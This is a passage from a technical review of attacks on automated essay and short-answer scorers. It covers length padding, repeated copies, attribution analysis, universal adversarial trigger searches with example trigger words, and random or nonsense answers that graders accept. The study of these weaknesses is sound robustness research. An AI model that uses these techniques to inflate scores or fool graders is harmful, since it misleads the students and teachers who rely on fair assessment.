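$$KL(p_{lvl}, q) = \sum_x p_{lvl}(x)\log\frac{p_{lvl}(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over words $x$, and a small value means the new essay uses words in similar proportions to essays at that level. With these three numbers, the GRU scorer reached a QWK of 0.772 on ASAP and an accuracy of 66.9% on TOEFL. The XLNet version reached 0.786 and 72.8%.

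Better agreement doesn't mean the scorer relies less on length. Length also affects the content numbers, because a short essay leaves out many of the words common at each level, and every missing word increases the difference. The new scorer also keeps the divisor that feeds length into the network. If a student wrote out the whole essay twice, the word proportions would stay the same but the sum of the states would roughly double. Jeon and Strube did not test their scorers on padded essays.

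### Repeating the same essay

A tester can separate the effect of length from that of content by lengthening an essay through repetition. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, did this with PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6. Although the title refers to LLMs, their scorer is DeBERTa trained on human-scored essays. It agreed closely with human raters, with a QWK of 0.87 on 10,356 test essays.

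Adding one copy of the essay to the original raised the average score by 0.93 points, and adding two copies raised it by 1.28. The table gives the average change for essays at each human score.

| Human score of the original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra copy | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Two extra copies | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |

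Adding one extra copy raised the scores of nearly 80% of the essays by at least one point after rounding. Adding two raised about half by one point and another 40% by two. Very few scores fell, so trying this would have carried little risk for a student.

For essays rated 6, a third copy erased most of the gain from the second. The maximum score limits how much the best essays can gain, but it doesn't explain this drop. Good essays are usually long already, so three copies may have been far longer than any essay the scorer was trained on.

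Ravindran and Choi also tested two kinds of impressive-looking padding. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the average score by 0.09 points, and adding a short paragraph of abstract, meaningless prose lowered it by 0.05. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the scorer may have detected that the padding didn't fit the topic. But the paragraph has only 26 words, about 7% of an average-length essay in ASAP 2.0. If doubling an essay adds 0.93 points, 7% more text might add only 0.07. The result is good evidence that adding a few fancy phrases doesn't raise scores, but not that adding several paragraphs of them would fail to.

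A program can easily detect an exact copy and remove it before scoring. An essay that restates each point in new words would be harder to catch, and the experiment doesn't show how the scorer would treat one. Ravindran and Choi suggest normalising for length and training on altered essays as defences, but don't test either.

Developers could also choose training essays whose lengths are similar at every score level, so that length doesn't predict the score within the training data. Some collections should contain enough suitable essays. In the data from a 2024 Kaggle competition, higher-scoring essays are generally much longer, but *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) found considerable overlap, including unexpectedly long essays with low scores. However, selecting essays this way would discard many typical ones,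 so the scorer might agree less well with human raters.

### Additions with and without a length limit

Kabra and colleagues used their toolkit to examine the same question, adding text to answers with and without a limit on the final length. Without the limit, the share of answers whose scores rose was 12 percentage points higher for text added at the start and 7 points higher for text added at the end. The limit made no difference for text added in the middle. The average rise was similar with and without the limit.

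The testers conclude that scores depend on length when text is added at the start or end. But extra words in the middle lengthen an answer just as much, so length alone can't explain the results. The limited version may also have removed more valuable sentences from the student's answer when the text was added at the start or end, which could account for part of the difference.

The single-criterion edits in *Inside the Scorer* are better controlled. The language model that made them had to stay within 10% of the original length, and two trained raters checked each result. Length therefore can't explain much of the change in score after such an edit.

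The toolkit also has a repetition test, which divides an answer into thirds, picks random sentences from each, and adds them back as a block. One altered answer about the Empire State Building states twice that a law banned airships from flying low over cities. Kabra and colleagues don't report separate figures for each scorer on this test. The people they surveyed deducted less for repetition than for any other kind of damage, so a scorer that lowered the score only slightly would be close to human judgement.

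### Deleting sentences

Deleting a sentence removes both words and content, so either could explain a lower score. A higher score is more informative because greater length can't explain it.

In the toolkit's deletion tests, the memory network raised 54% of the scores, by an average of 30% of the score range, and lowered the others by an average of 22%. If no score stayed the same, the deletions raised scores by about 6% of the range on average. EASE must also have raised most scores after deletions, given its high average over all the tests. An engine that mainly rewarded length would have lowered those scores, which adds to the doubts about how the testers processed the altered answers.

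The position of the deleted sentences made little difference. The share of scores that rose was about two percentage points higher for random deletions than for deletions from the start or end. Deleting the final sentences raised more than half of the scores from three of the five scorers. Kabra and colleagues infer that the scorers are poor at checking for a conclusion. That is plausible for the long persuasive essays, but many answers to questions 3 to 6 have only a few sentences and may not have a separate conclusion.

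In one example, deleting the opening sentences of an essay about library censorship lowered its score from 4 to 3 with both the LSTM and the memory network. The EASE score stayed at 4, the SkipFlow score rose from 2 to 3, and the BERT score rose from 3 to 4.

### Text beyond the input limit

A simple BERT scorer processes only the first 510 word pieces of an essay, so whether a change affects the score can depend on its position. For example, if a tester adds or removes 190 pieces at the end of a 770-piece essay, about a quarter of its length, the score stays the same because the first 510 pieces are unchanged.

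| Change | What the scorer processes |
|---|---|
| 190 pieces added at the end | The same 510 pieces as before |
| 190 pieces added at the start | The padding and the first 320 pieces of the essay |
| Last 190 pieces deleted | The same 510 pieces as before |
| First 190 pieces deleted | Pieces 191 to 700 of the original |
| Whole essay repeated | The same 510 pieces as before |

If a scorer cuts off its input before an essay's conclusion, it would appear perfectly robust to repetition and to padding at the end, and overstable when the conclusion was missing. These results would not show how it judges writing. Padding at the start, however, pushes part of the student's answer out of the input, so a lower score might reflect that loss.

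Jeon and Strube's figures allow a rough estimate of how many ASAP essays exceed BERT's 512-token limit. Answers to question 8 average 770 tokens, with a standard deviation of 269. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, more than 80% of these answers are over the limit, along with about 40% of the answers to questions 1 and 2. All answers to questions 3 and 4 would fit, at no more than 452 tokens each. These counts treat most words as one token, but BERT splits some words into several, so the true shares over the limit are probably higher.

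The limit doesn't apply to every transformer scorer. The toolkit's BERT model processes sentences separately, and DeBERTa represents the distance between words in a way that allows much longer inputs. Ravindran and Choi state DeBERTa's maximum as 24,528 tokens, but their formula gives 12,276. Either is more than enough for three copies of their longest essay, which total 5,706 tokens.

### Length and LLM graders

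Studies of language models that judge chatbot replies have found a verbosity bias, meaning that the models tend to prefer longer replies. Essay studies have not consistently found the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared human scores for essays of different lengths with scores from four language models of at most three billion parameters. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and scoring method, the models' ratings became less generous as length increased. When one of the models gave a single overall score, it overrated the shortest quarter of the essays by 22% of the score range and underrated the longest quarter by 7%.

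This pattern doesn't show that the models penalise length, because a grader that gave every essay the same middling score would also produce it. Such a grader would overrate weak essays, which are usually short, and underrate strong ones, which are usually long. The models' scores were nearly as uninformative, with QWK values between 0.06 and 0.23 for overall scores. The best method reached only 0.388, well below the length-only rule.

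Scoring content, organisation and other qualities separately, and stretching those scores to fill the scale, reduced the problem. For the model above, the errors became +8% for the shortest quarter of essays and +3% for the longest. Some of the improvement may come from the stretching, which spreads out bunched scores. Nguyen and colleagues did not test padded essays, and larger models may behave differently.

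*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores correlated with essay length at 0.47, compared with 0.71 for human scores. The paper suggests that the model follows the rubric more closely and does not give essays higher scores just for being longer.

A simpler explanation is that when a model agrees only moderately with human graders, its scores will usually also correlate less with length than theirs do. If the model's scores were related to length only through the qualities that people reward, their expected correlation with length would be the human scores' correlation with length multiplied by the correlation between model and human scores. The correlation between model and human scores is about 0.6 on ASAP 2.0, judging from the published agreement and the spread of the scores. The last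 column below gives the expected correlation with length for ASAP 2.0 and for two collections of English learners' essays, DREsS and ELLIPSE.

| Essays | Human scores and length | Llama scores and length | Expected from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | about 0.4 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | about 0.2 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | about 0.1 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's correlation with length is close to what moderate agreement would produce, so there is little sign that it resists the influence of length. On the other two sets, its scores correlate more strongly with length than agreement alone would predict. ELLIPSE raters mostly judge language skills such as grammar and vocabulary, and the model may be giving credit for the development of ideas, which the rubric doesn't cover.

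More detailed instructions may not help. When *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* replaced a short instruction with the full rubric, the same model's QWK rose from 0.533 to 0.601 on ASAP 2.0 but fell from 0.321 to 0.235 on ELLIPSE. The paper didn't compare length correlations under the two instructions or test an explicit instruction to ignore length.

Controlled padding gives clearer evidence of whether length itself affects scores. Walsh and Ivan lengthened answers in several ways and rescored them. Repeating the whole answer increased the average length from 54 to 107 words and lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, which was 3.12. Naming the skill under test made them 14% longer and also had almost no effect.

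Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast with DeBERTa's gain of 0.93 points. Walsh and Ivan's system scores answers for behaviour such as resolving a conflict, and a second copy of an answer adds no new behaviour. They suggest that the score fell because repetition made the answers less clear. Their result may not apply to a language model that gives a long essay one overall score, because the answers they tested were short and the test did not assess writing quality.

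## Which words decide the score

Most perturbation tests change an answer and record how the score changes. Singla and colleagues also divided the score among the words of the essay. They wanted to explain why heavy damage to an essay can have little effect on its score while a few added words have a large one. The study, released in 2021 and published in *Dialogue & Discourse* in 2023, covers SkipFlow, the memory network and a BERT scorer, with 100 essays for each ASAP question.

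### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method, called integrated gradients. It compares the essay with a baseline, an input that stands for having no essay at all, in which all the numbers in the word vectors are zero. A program then raises them in small steps to their real values and measures, at each step, how strongly the score responds to each number. For number $i$, the result is

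$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the scorer, $x$ the essay, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the distance travelled between them. A word's attribution, or share of the score, is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. Measuring the response only at the finished essay would be simpler but can miss important words. For example, if an essay has already reached the top score, a small change to any word may have no effect.

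The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the essay's score minus the baseline's score.

Take the four-word essay "Libraries should keep books" and an invented scorer with a scale from 0 to 10. It gives 3 points for "libraries" and 2 for "books", deducts 1 for "should", and adds 4 if "keep" and "books" both appear. With $a$ for the strength of each word, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the score is

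$$F = 3a_{libraries} - a_{should} + 2a_{books} + 4\,a_{keep}\,a_{books}$$

The essay scores 8 and the baseline scores 0. The first three terms enter the attributions unchanged. For the pair, the response to "keep" is $4a_{books}$, which grows from 0 to 4 along the path and averages 2. The same holds for "books", so each word gets 2 of the pair's 4 points.

| Word | Own points | Share of the pair | Attribution | Change in score if deleted |
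|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| should | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| keep | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| books | 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Total | | | 8 | |

Deleting "keep" lowers the score by 4 points, twice its attribution, because the half of the pair's points credited to "books" is lost too. An attribution therefore divides the score among the words but doesn't predict how much the score will change if a word is deleted.

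Singla and colleagues chose the all-zero baseline because an empty essay should score zero under the rubrics, so the attributions would add up to the essay's score. That works only if the scorer gives the baseline a score near zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check. Singla and colleagues checked that the attributions matched the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's to within 5%, but they can match whatever score the baseline gets. The ASAP training essays include no empty ones, so nothing in training forces the scorer to give an empty essay zero.

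### What each scorer credits

SkipFlow gave almost no credit to anything after the first 30% of an essay. Within that 30%, it mostly credited words related to the topic. For question 2, about censorship in libraries, these included "offensive", "movies" and "censorship". In one essay, "books" and "magazines" lowered the score every time they appeared.

Words throughout the essay contributed to the memory network's score, but function words such as "to", "of" and "are" contributed more than "shelves" or "libraries". The same word could raise the score of one essay and lower that of another. This wouldn't happen if the model simply added up a fixed value for each word, so a word's effect must have depended partly on the rest of the essay.

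For BERT, most of the credit went to the special markers at the start and end of its input instead of to words. Every essay has the same markers, so they can't by themselves explain why one essay scores higher than another. The baseline may partly explain why the markers got so much credit. The attributions must add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the essay's, including any part common to all essays, some of which could easily be credited to the markers. For the memory network, Singla and colleagues kept the stored essays unchanged in the baseline to measure only the effect of the student's words. Keeping BERT's markers in its baseline would have served the same purpose, but they don't report doing so.

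Singla and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002%. This can't be the typical change for SkipFlow, because its scores changed by 10% after shuffling and the attributions have to add up to the score minus a constant. Shuffling also moves most of the opening words to later parts of the essay, where SkipFlow gives hardly any credit. The figure may be an average in which increases and decreases cancel out, in which case it would be little evidence of whether word order matters.

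### Deleting the least credited words

Singla and colleagues next deleted words from each essay, starting with those with the least credit. BERT kept 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words deleted, and the other two scorers withstood more deletions. The published curves are for question 7, and the results for the other questions were similar. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), the earlier version of the study, gives more detail for two of the scorers. Its falls in score are percentages of the score range.

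| Words deleted | SkipFlow: essays that scored lower | SkipFlow: mean fall | Memory network: essays that scored lower | Memory network: mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 1.0% | 32% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 63% | 7.4% | 95% | 8% |
| 80% | 83% | 22% | 95% | 15% |

These means probably include the essays whose scores didn't change, because a reported score from 0 to 30 can't fall by less than one point, or 3.3% of the range. If so, the 18% of essays that SkipFlow marked down after the smallest deletion lost about 1.6 points each.

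The scorers penalize missing words too lightly. The memory network lowered the scores of nearly all the essays that had lost 60% of their words, but only by an average of 2.4 points out of 30.

Parekh and colleagues also found that, on average, 31% of an essay's words were enough to bring SkipFlow's score within one point of the original, while the memory network needed 51.5%. SkipFlow's figure is very close to the 30% of the essay that gets any credit. The 31% may therefore be mostly the essay's opening, with much of its original wording and order intact.

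The formula in the 2021 study ranks words from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so deleting from the end of the list would start with words that count against the essay. Scores should then rise at first, but only 0.3% of them did. Either the testers ranked words by the size of the attribution and ignored its sign, or negative attributions poorly predict the effect of removing a word.

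The text left after deletion is sometimes readable. One example that had lost 40% of its words begins, "In the end patience rewards better than impatience," and the next sentence is readable too. A human scorer might deduct points for missing detail but could still follow this version.

### Are the scorers bags of words?

A bag-of-words model scores an essay by which words it contains and how often, ignoring their order. Singla and colleagues conclude that all three scorers essentially work this way. Their best evidence is that shuffling sentences or individual words changed scores little. The deletion tests are weaker evidence, because a scorer could ignore a quarter of the words and still depend on the order of the rest.

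Replacing the most credited and least credited tenths of the words with words that had similar vectors changed scores by an average of 9.8% for SkipFlow, 2.4% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. The scorers therefore depend on something close to the words' general meaning rather than the exact words.

Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scorers. In one test, they swapped the positions of 30% of the words in half of an essay's sentences. In another, they shuffled whole sentences across the essay. The table gives the average change on a scale from 1 to 5.

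| Scorer | TOEFL essays: words swapped | TOEFL essays: sentences shuffled | ELLIPSE essays: words swapped | ELLIPSE essays: sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −1.26 | −0.01 | −0.57 | −0.02 |
| RoBERTa | −1.13 | −0.02 | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| DeBERTa | −1.24 | −0.06 | −0.64 | −0.07 |

These models' scores changed a lot when the words within sentences were out of order, but hardly at all when the sentences were. "Bag of sentences" would therefore describe the models better than "bag of words", since a bag-of-words model would show no change in any column.

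Differences in training may explain why the two studies disagree about BERT. Wang and colleagues trained the whole network on scored essays. Singla and colleagues pooled BERT's existing vectors and passed the result through a single output layer. Pooling discards the order of the vectors, and the output layer can't recover it. Singla and colleagues report that training BERT further made no significant difference, but they seem to mean its agreement with human raters, not its response to damaged essays. The choice of essays could also matter. Both collections used by Wang and colleagues come from learners of English, whose grammar varies widely and affects their scores, whereas some ASAP rubrics give grammar no weight.

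Wang and colleagues are partly right to object that integrated gradients ignores interactions between words and so can't capture cohesion or syntax. In the four-word example, the attributions include the points for the pair, but the totals don't show that "keep" received its 2 points only because "books" was there. A list of per-word attributions therefore makes the scorer look like a bag-of-words model even when it isn't one.

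The credits also depend on the method. Suppose a score equals the lower of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, while a method based on Shapley values, from the theory of cost sharing, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the path from baseline to input in advance. For an essay, this path includes words at a tenth or half of their strength, and scorers aren't trained on such inputs.

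The conclusion is therefore too broad. For transformers trained on scored essays, the evidence is against it at the level of words but supports it at the level of sentences. It is more plausible for SkipFlow and the memory network, but the attributions add little to what shuffling had already shown.

### Why word choice is enough

The training data is probably the cause. Nobody shuffled the ASAP essays or planted false statements in them before training, so learning to detect either change would hardly reduce a network's error. Vocabulary does vary from essay to essay, and it correlates with the score.

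This account also fits the results of Wang and colleagues. Learners' essays often contain grammatical errors but rarely have their sentences in random order, and the scorers trained on them detected faulty grammar but missed shuffled sentences. It fits the experiments by Farag and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues too, whose networks learned to recognise shuffled essays once the training data included some.

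### Universal triggers

If a scorer relies on associations between words and scores, it should also be easy to raise or lower its scores by adding certain words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to find the words that change a model's output most. A universal trigger is a short word sequence that shifts the output for almost any text it is added to.

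The search starts with a meaningless sequence such as "the the the", placed in front of a batch of texts. The attacker chooses a target output and measures the error $L$, which shows how far the model is from producing it. For each position $i$ in the trigger, the program calculates how the error would respond to a small change in the current word's vector $e_i$. It then looks through the vocabulary $V$ for the replacement $e'$ that should reduce the error most:

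$$\underset{e' \in V}{\arg\min}\;(e' - e_i)^\top\,\nabla_{e_i} L$$

This is only an estimate, because it treats the model as linear around the current word. The program therefore keeps several of the best candidates, measures their real effect on the batch, and repeats the process with new batches. The search requires full access to the model, but a student could use the result without that access, just by memorising a few words.

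Wallace and colleagues tested a model on film reviews and found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding one word reduced it to 46%, and adding ten words reduced it to 13%. They excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove very little.

Singla and colleagues applied the search to essay scorers, looking for some triggers that raise scores and others that lower them. They published results for five of the eight questions. Each cell below gives the average share of essays whose scores moved in the intended direction, with the lowest and highest shares for a single question in brackets.

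| Words in the trigger | SkipFlow, raised | BERT, raised | Memory network, raised | SkipFlow, lowered | BERT, lowered | Memory network, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% (43–100) | 65% (46–89) | 69% (41–89) | 51% (14–81) | 50% (27–77) | 49% (15–80) |
| 5 | 77% (44–100) | 69% (49–90) | 73% (43–96) | 51% (13–83) | 52% (33–79) | 50% (19–77) |
| 10 | 84% (55–100) | 76% (55–91) | 83% (59–99) | 58% (18–94) | 61% (41–84) | 57% (20–88) |
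| 20 | 90% (67–100) | 84% (61–95) | 90% (71–100) | 69% (27–99) | 69% (49–89) | 65% (20–94) |

Longer triggers work better, and raising scores is easier than lowering them. But the table doesn't support the study's headline figures. In their summary, Singla and colleagues report that adding a few words changes the scores of about 95% of essays, and elsewhere they report a success rate of about 99% for three-word triggers. A three-word trigger raised at least 95% of the scores in only one of the 15 combinations of scorer and question, SkipFlow on question 4. Five-word triggers did so in three. No trigger of ten words or fewer lowered 95% of the scores in any combination.

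The weakest results may be no better than chance. Question 8 has a scale of 61 points, so almost any added words could move a score up or down. Three random words might raise about half the scores, and the best three-word triggers raised only 41% to 46%. The table has no row for random words, which would have shown whether the triggers did any better.

Success also depends on the question. Raising scores was easiest on questions 4 and 6, and lowering them was easiest on 7 and 8. Three words make up 2% to 3% of an average answer to question 4 but less than 0.5% of one to question 8. That may explain why scores on question 4 were easier to raise, but not why scores on question 8 were easier to lower.

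Some triggers had very large effects. On question 5, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised all of SkipFlow's scores, by an average of half the scale. On question 2, "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of them, by an average of 30% of the scale. Question 5 asks about the mood of a memoir, so a good answer could well mention gratitude, but three words outside any sentence should not raise a score by half the scale. Wallace and colleagues banned relevant words from their triggers. Singla and colleagues mention no such ban, so some of their triggers may work partly as keyword stuffing.

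### Why triggers work

Singla and colleagues estimate that about 80% of triggers found on one question also work on another. They describe three-word triggers that raised 95% of the scores on a different question. That rate is higher than the average success rate on the original question, so the second question must have been easy to attack. In their plotted example, they apply a 20-word trigger found on question 5 to question 4, where nearly every trigger succeeded.

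They trace the effect to words that occur mostly in essays with one particular score. They measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a score $s$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$PMI(w, s) = \log\frac{p(w, s)}{p(w)\,p(s)}$$

A PMI of zero means no association. On question 4, "homesickness" had a PMI of 1.78 with the top score, and the misspelling "conclution" had a PMI of 1.33 with a score of zero. The paper states once that the most harmful triggers have the lowest PMI, but this contradicts the rest of its argument and is probably a mistake.

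Both associations make sense. Question 4 is about a story in which a girl misses her home country, so writers of good answers have reason to use "homesickness", and weak writers make more spelling mistakes. The scorer learned these associations from the training essays, where they are true, but it also applies them when a student has merely added a word, and there they no longer hold.

However, high PMI is weaker evidence than it seems, because rare words nearly always have it. If a word occurs in only one essay, and a tenth of all essays share that essay's score, the word's PMI with that score is $\log 10$, or 2.3 with natural logarithms, even if the word had nothing to do with the score. Many triggers are rare, such as "yawing", "tallet" and "bibliotheque". To show that the association matters, researchers would have to compare triggers with equally rare words that have no effect, or retrain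 the scorer without the essays that contain the triggers. Some triggers may not occur in the training essays. Their effect would then have to come from word vectors unlike any the scorer was trained on, which could also help explain why triggers transfer between questions.

The large effects don't fit the bag-of-words account very well. If a scorer averaged the values of 150 words, three added words could raise the score by half the scale only if each were worth about 26 times the whole scale. Singla and colleagues found that trigger words get about three times the attribution of words in a normal essay, a pattern they later used to detect triggers. That is far too little to explain such a rise, unless large positive and negative attributions mostly cancel out in a normal essay. More probably, the trigger also changes how the network processes the words that follow. In a recurrent network,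 words at the start can affect every later state.

### Explanations beyond single words

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) explain scores through properties of the whole text. They trained six DeBERTa scorers on answers to three questions for grades 6 and 8, with separate models for expression and for conventions such as grammar. They measured 61 features of each answer, including vocabulary, sentence structure and readability, and trained a simpler model to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features alone. On new answers, the simpler model reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores.

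Hemenway and Wolfe checked this match before interpreting any feature. Integrated gradients lacks this useful safeguard because its attributions add up correctly by construction, whether or not they give a helpful picture of the scorer. The check also showed that some explanations were too simple. When they combined the features into six broad groups, such as vocabulary and cohesion, the match fell to between 33% and 57%.

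The most important feature in all six cases was called cohesion strength. It combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so an answer can get a high value partly by being long. Another leading feature, completeness, depends only on the number of sentences, up to five. The result is therefore compatible with a scorer that rewards length.

The models for conventions are more worrying. Features that one researcher had linked to the conventions rubric made up only 12% to 18% of the importance of the leading features, compared with 90% to 95% for expression. The models may be judging grammar by the general quality of the answer. But the grammar features were crude, and Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that better ones might have given a different result. The match they report also applies only to ordinary answers. Length and vocabulary could predict DeBERTa's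 scores for those answers almost perfectly and still fail to predict its scores for shuffled or padded ones.

Other recent work looks inside language models that score essays from instructions. Singla and colleagues were surprised that a BERT scorer ignored order and grammar, since other researchers had found such information in BERT's vectors. *Inside the Scorer* shows that a model can hold information without using it much. The study examined 25 models of up to about ten billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. A simple formula could predict human scores on 75 exam answers from each model's internal activity. At the best layer, the formula explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores for the longest task and 43% for the shortest. Its predictive power had typically dropped by a third by the final layer, where the model produces its own score. *Activations as Features*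 (2025) found that such internal signals can also separate good essays from weak ones across different questions, and that the choice of model mattered more than its size.

*Inside the Scorer* then tested what the models use to score answers. The researchers compared good answers with deliberately weakened versions to derive an internal direction for each criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. They added these directions to the model's activity while it scored a weakened answer. If the model assessed each criterion separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with weak grammar much more than the vocabulary direction did. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than directions for other criteria, a difference of less than 2% of its effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect.

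This is better evidence about causes than attributions are, because the researchers changed the model's activity and measured the result. It suggests that a score labelled "grammar" may mostly reflect a general impression of quality, as human ratings sometimes do. However, the models were weak graders, and their median correlation with human scores was 0.41. The seven best, which reached at least 0.6, showed the same lack of separation, but the study included no models trained on scored essays and none of the largest language models.

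## Attacks on short-answer grading

Short answers are graded on their content. *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the favourite food of pandas. The expected answer is "Pandas eat bamboo", but a grader should also accept "bamboo" and "Pendas are eating bambboo", because spelling and grammar don't matter as long as the answer is understandable.

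Many attacks exploit this tolerance. Short answers also give a grader little text to assess. Two added words make up a quarter of an eight-word answer but only 0.5% of a 400-word essay. Short answers are often marked either right or wrong, so a small shift in the grader's output can earn full credit.

### Classifying and matching

Developers train a classification-based grader on scored answers to one question. The grader learns which words and fragments go with each score, so a wrong answer can get a high score if it contains the right fragments, whatever surrounds them.

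A matching grader compares a new answer with a reference answer or with stored answers that people have scored. The medical exam grader that Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues studied finds the most similar stored answer and copies its label if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It therefore marks a wrong answer correct when the closest match is a correct answer. Matching graders need fewer scored answers than classifiers, which makes them attractive for new exam questions.

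Some graders combine the two designs. A BERT grader can take the reference answer and the student's answer as input and learn to label the pair. In principle it compares the two texts, but it can also learn shortcuts that depend on the student's words alone.

Many classifying graders use character n-grams, sequences of *n* neighbouring characters, to handle misspellings. The word "bamboo" contains four three-letter sequences (bam, amb, mbo and boo), and the misspelling "bambboo" contains three of them. This works well on honest mistakes. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier study in which introducing up to 50% spelling errors into each answer did not significantly affect scoring. But text that contains no words can also contain n-grams that count as evidence of a correct answer.

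### Twenty-five kinds of wrong answer

Ding and colleagues tested this with the short-answer counterpart of the ASAP essays, which has ten questions on science and English, 17,043 training answers and 5,224 test answers. They generated wrong answers in seven ways. The examples come from a question about how pandas and koalas resemble each other and how both differ from pythons.

| Method | How it works | Part of an example |
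|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Draws letters and spaces with equal probability | "fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter" |
| Random words | Draws words with equal probability from the vocabulary of a general English collection | "footage flubbed birthplace" |
| Character sequences | Joins pieces of one to five characters, drawn by frequency | "nothke fthon thechaney adas eatats" |
| Word sequences | Joins pieces of one to five words, drawn by frequency | "share the most is koalas basically" |
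| Content burst | Lists nouns from the question's material and student answers | "bamboo koala eucalyptus python" |
| Shuffled words | Reorders the words of a correct answer | "bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas" |
| Model-written text | Has GPT-2, an early language model, continue the first 5% of a real answer | "So the panda has to eat bamboo" |

The researchers made character and word sequences at all five lengths from each of two sources, the general English collection and the student answers, which gave 20 sets. The other methods added five more. Each set has 1,000 answers, for a total of 25,000.

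They drew each piece independently of the one before it because conventional models, in which each word depends on the previous ones, had produced too many answers with correct content in a pilot. For the same reason, they built the content bursts from nouns alone and did not train GPT-2 on the task.

These precautions probably didn't remove every answer that deserves credit. One answer built from five-word pieces includes the phrase "that pandas and koalas are specialist", which is part of the right answer. Answers with shuffled words may also deserve some credit. Ding and colleagues would accept "bamboo" for the panda question but reject "bamboo Pandas eat like to", even though it contains the accepted answer and its meaning is easy to guess. Random characters, however, clearly deserve no credit.

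### How many the graders accepted

The researchers tested two graders that work as classifiers. One was a feature-based engine that used up to 10,000 character sequences, up to 10,000 word sequences and the length of the answer. The other was a neural scorer, a recurrent network that processed both words and characters. On real answers, the neural scorer agreed more closely with human raters (QWK of 0.77, against 0.67 for the feature-based engine).

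On wrong answers, however, the neural scorer did worse than the feature-based engine in all 25 sets. On average, it accepted about 47% of them, compared with 23% for the feature-based engine. An answer counted as accepted if it scored above zero on a scale up to 2 or 3, so many of these answers may have earned only partial credit.

Text drawn from student answers fooled both graders more often than text drawn from general English. Longer character sequences from student answers worked better than shorter ones, probably because they contain more whole words. The feature-based engine was most vulnerable to shuffled answers, passing up to 60% of them.

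Both systems did much worse on some questions than on average. The feature-based engine accepted more than 90% of the random character strings on question 2 (chemistry), and the neural scorer did the same on question 10 (physics).

### The role of character fragments

The feature-based engine accepted random strings such as "nswvtnvakgxpm" on question 2. Ding and colleagues examined the highest-scoring random strings and found that the three most influential fragments were "ns", "nv" and "kg". The first two occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is itself a useful word in a chemistry answer.

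Those three fragments can't explain the whole 90%. The 26 letters and a space make 729 possible pairs, so a random string of 200 characters contains at least one of the three only about 56% of the time. The engine's thousands of other fragments must have contributed too.

When Ding and colleagues removed the fragments (character sequences and single words), leaving only longer word sequences and length, the engine rejected every answer in most of the sets. This further shows that the engine had accepted random strings because of the fragments, and that it rejects text in which it recognises nothing.

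The neural scorer's errors are harder to explain. Removing its character input improved its results on character sequences and random words by about 15%, but it still accepted many wrong answers of most kinds. One possible reason is that it keeps the highest value of each internal feature across the whole answer, so a single relevant word can count fully even when surrounded by nonsense. Another is that it predicts a score on a continuous scale, so if unfamiliar text produces a value near the middle, rounding turns it into partial credit. The study doesn't test which explanation is correct.

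### What the countermeasures cost

A grader can easily reject nonsense if it may also reject unusual but correct answers. Without character sequences and single words as features, the feature-based engine cannot connect "bambboo" with "bamboo". A one-word answer contains no two-word sequences, so the engine would have to score it by length alone. Removing these features was also an incomplete defence, as the engine still accepted up to 40% of the answers built from word sequences.

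Ding and colleagues also tried adding grammatical information, on the theory that nonsense lacks sentence structure. Adding the 1,000 most frequent grammatical relations between pairs of words raised the rejection rate by less than 2%. Part-of-speech sequences didn't help, and they made the engine perform worse on text drawn from general English.

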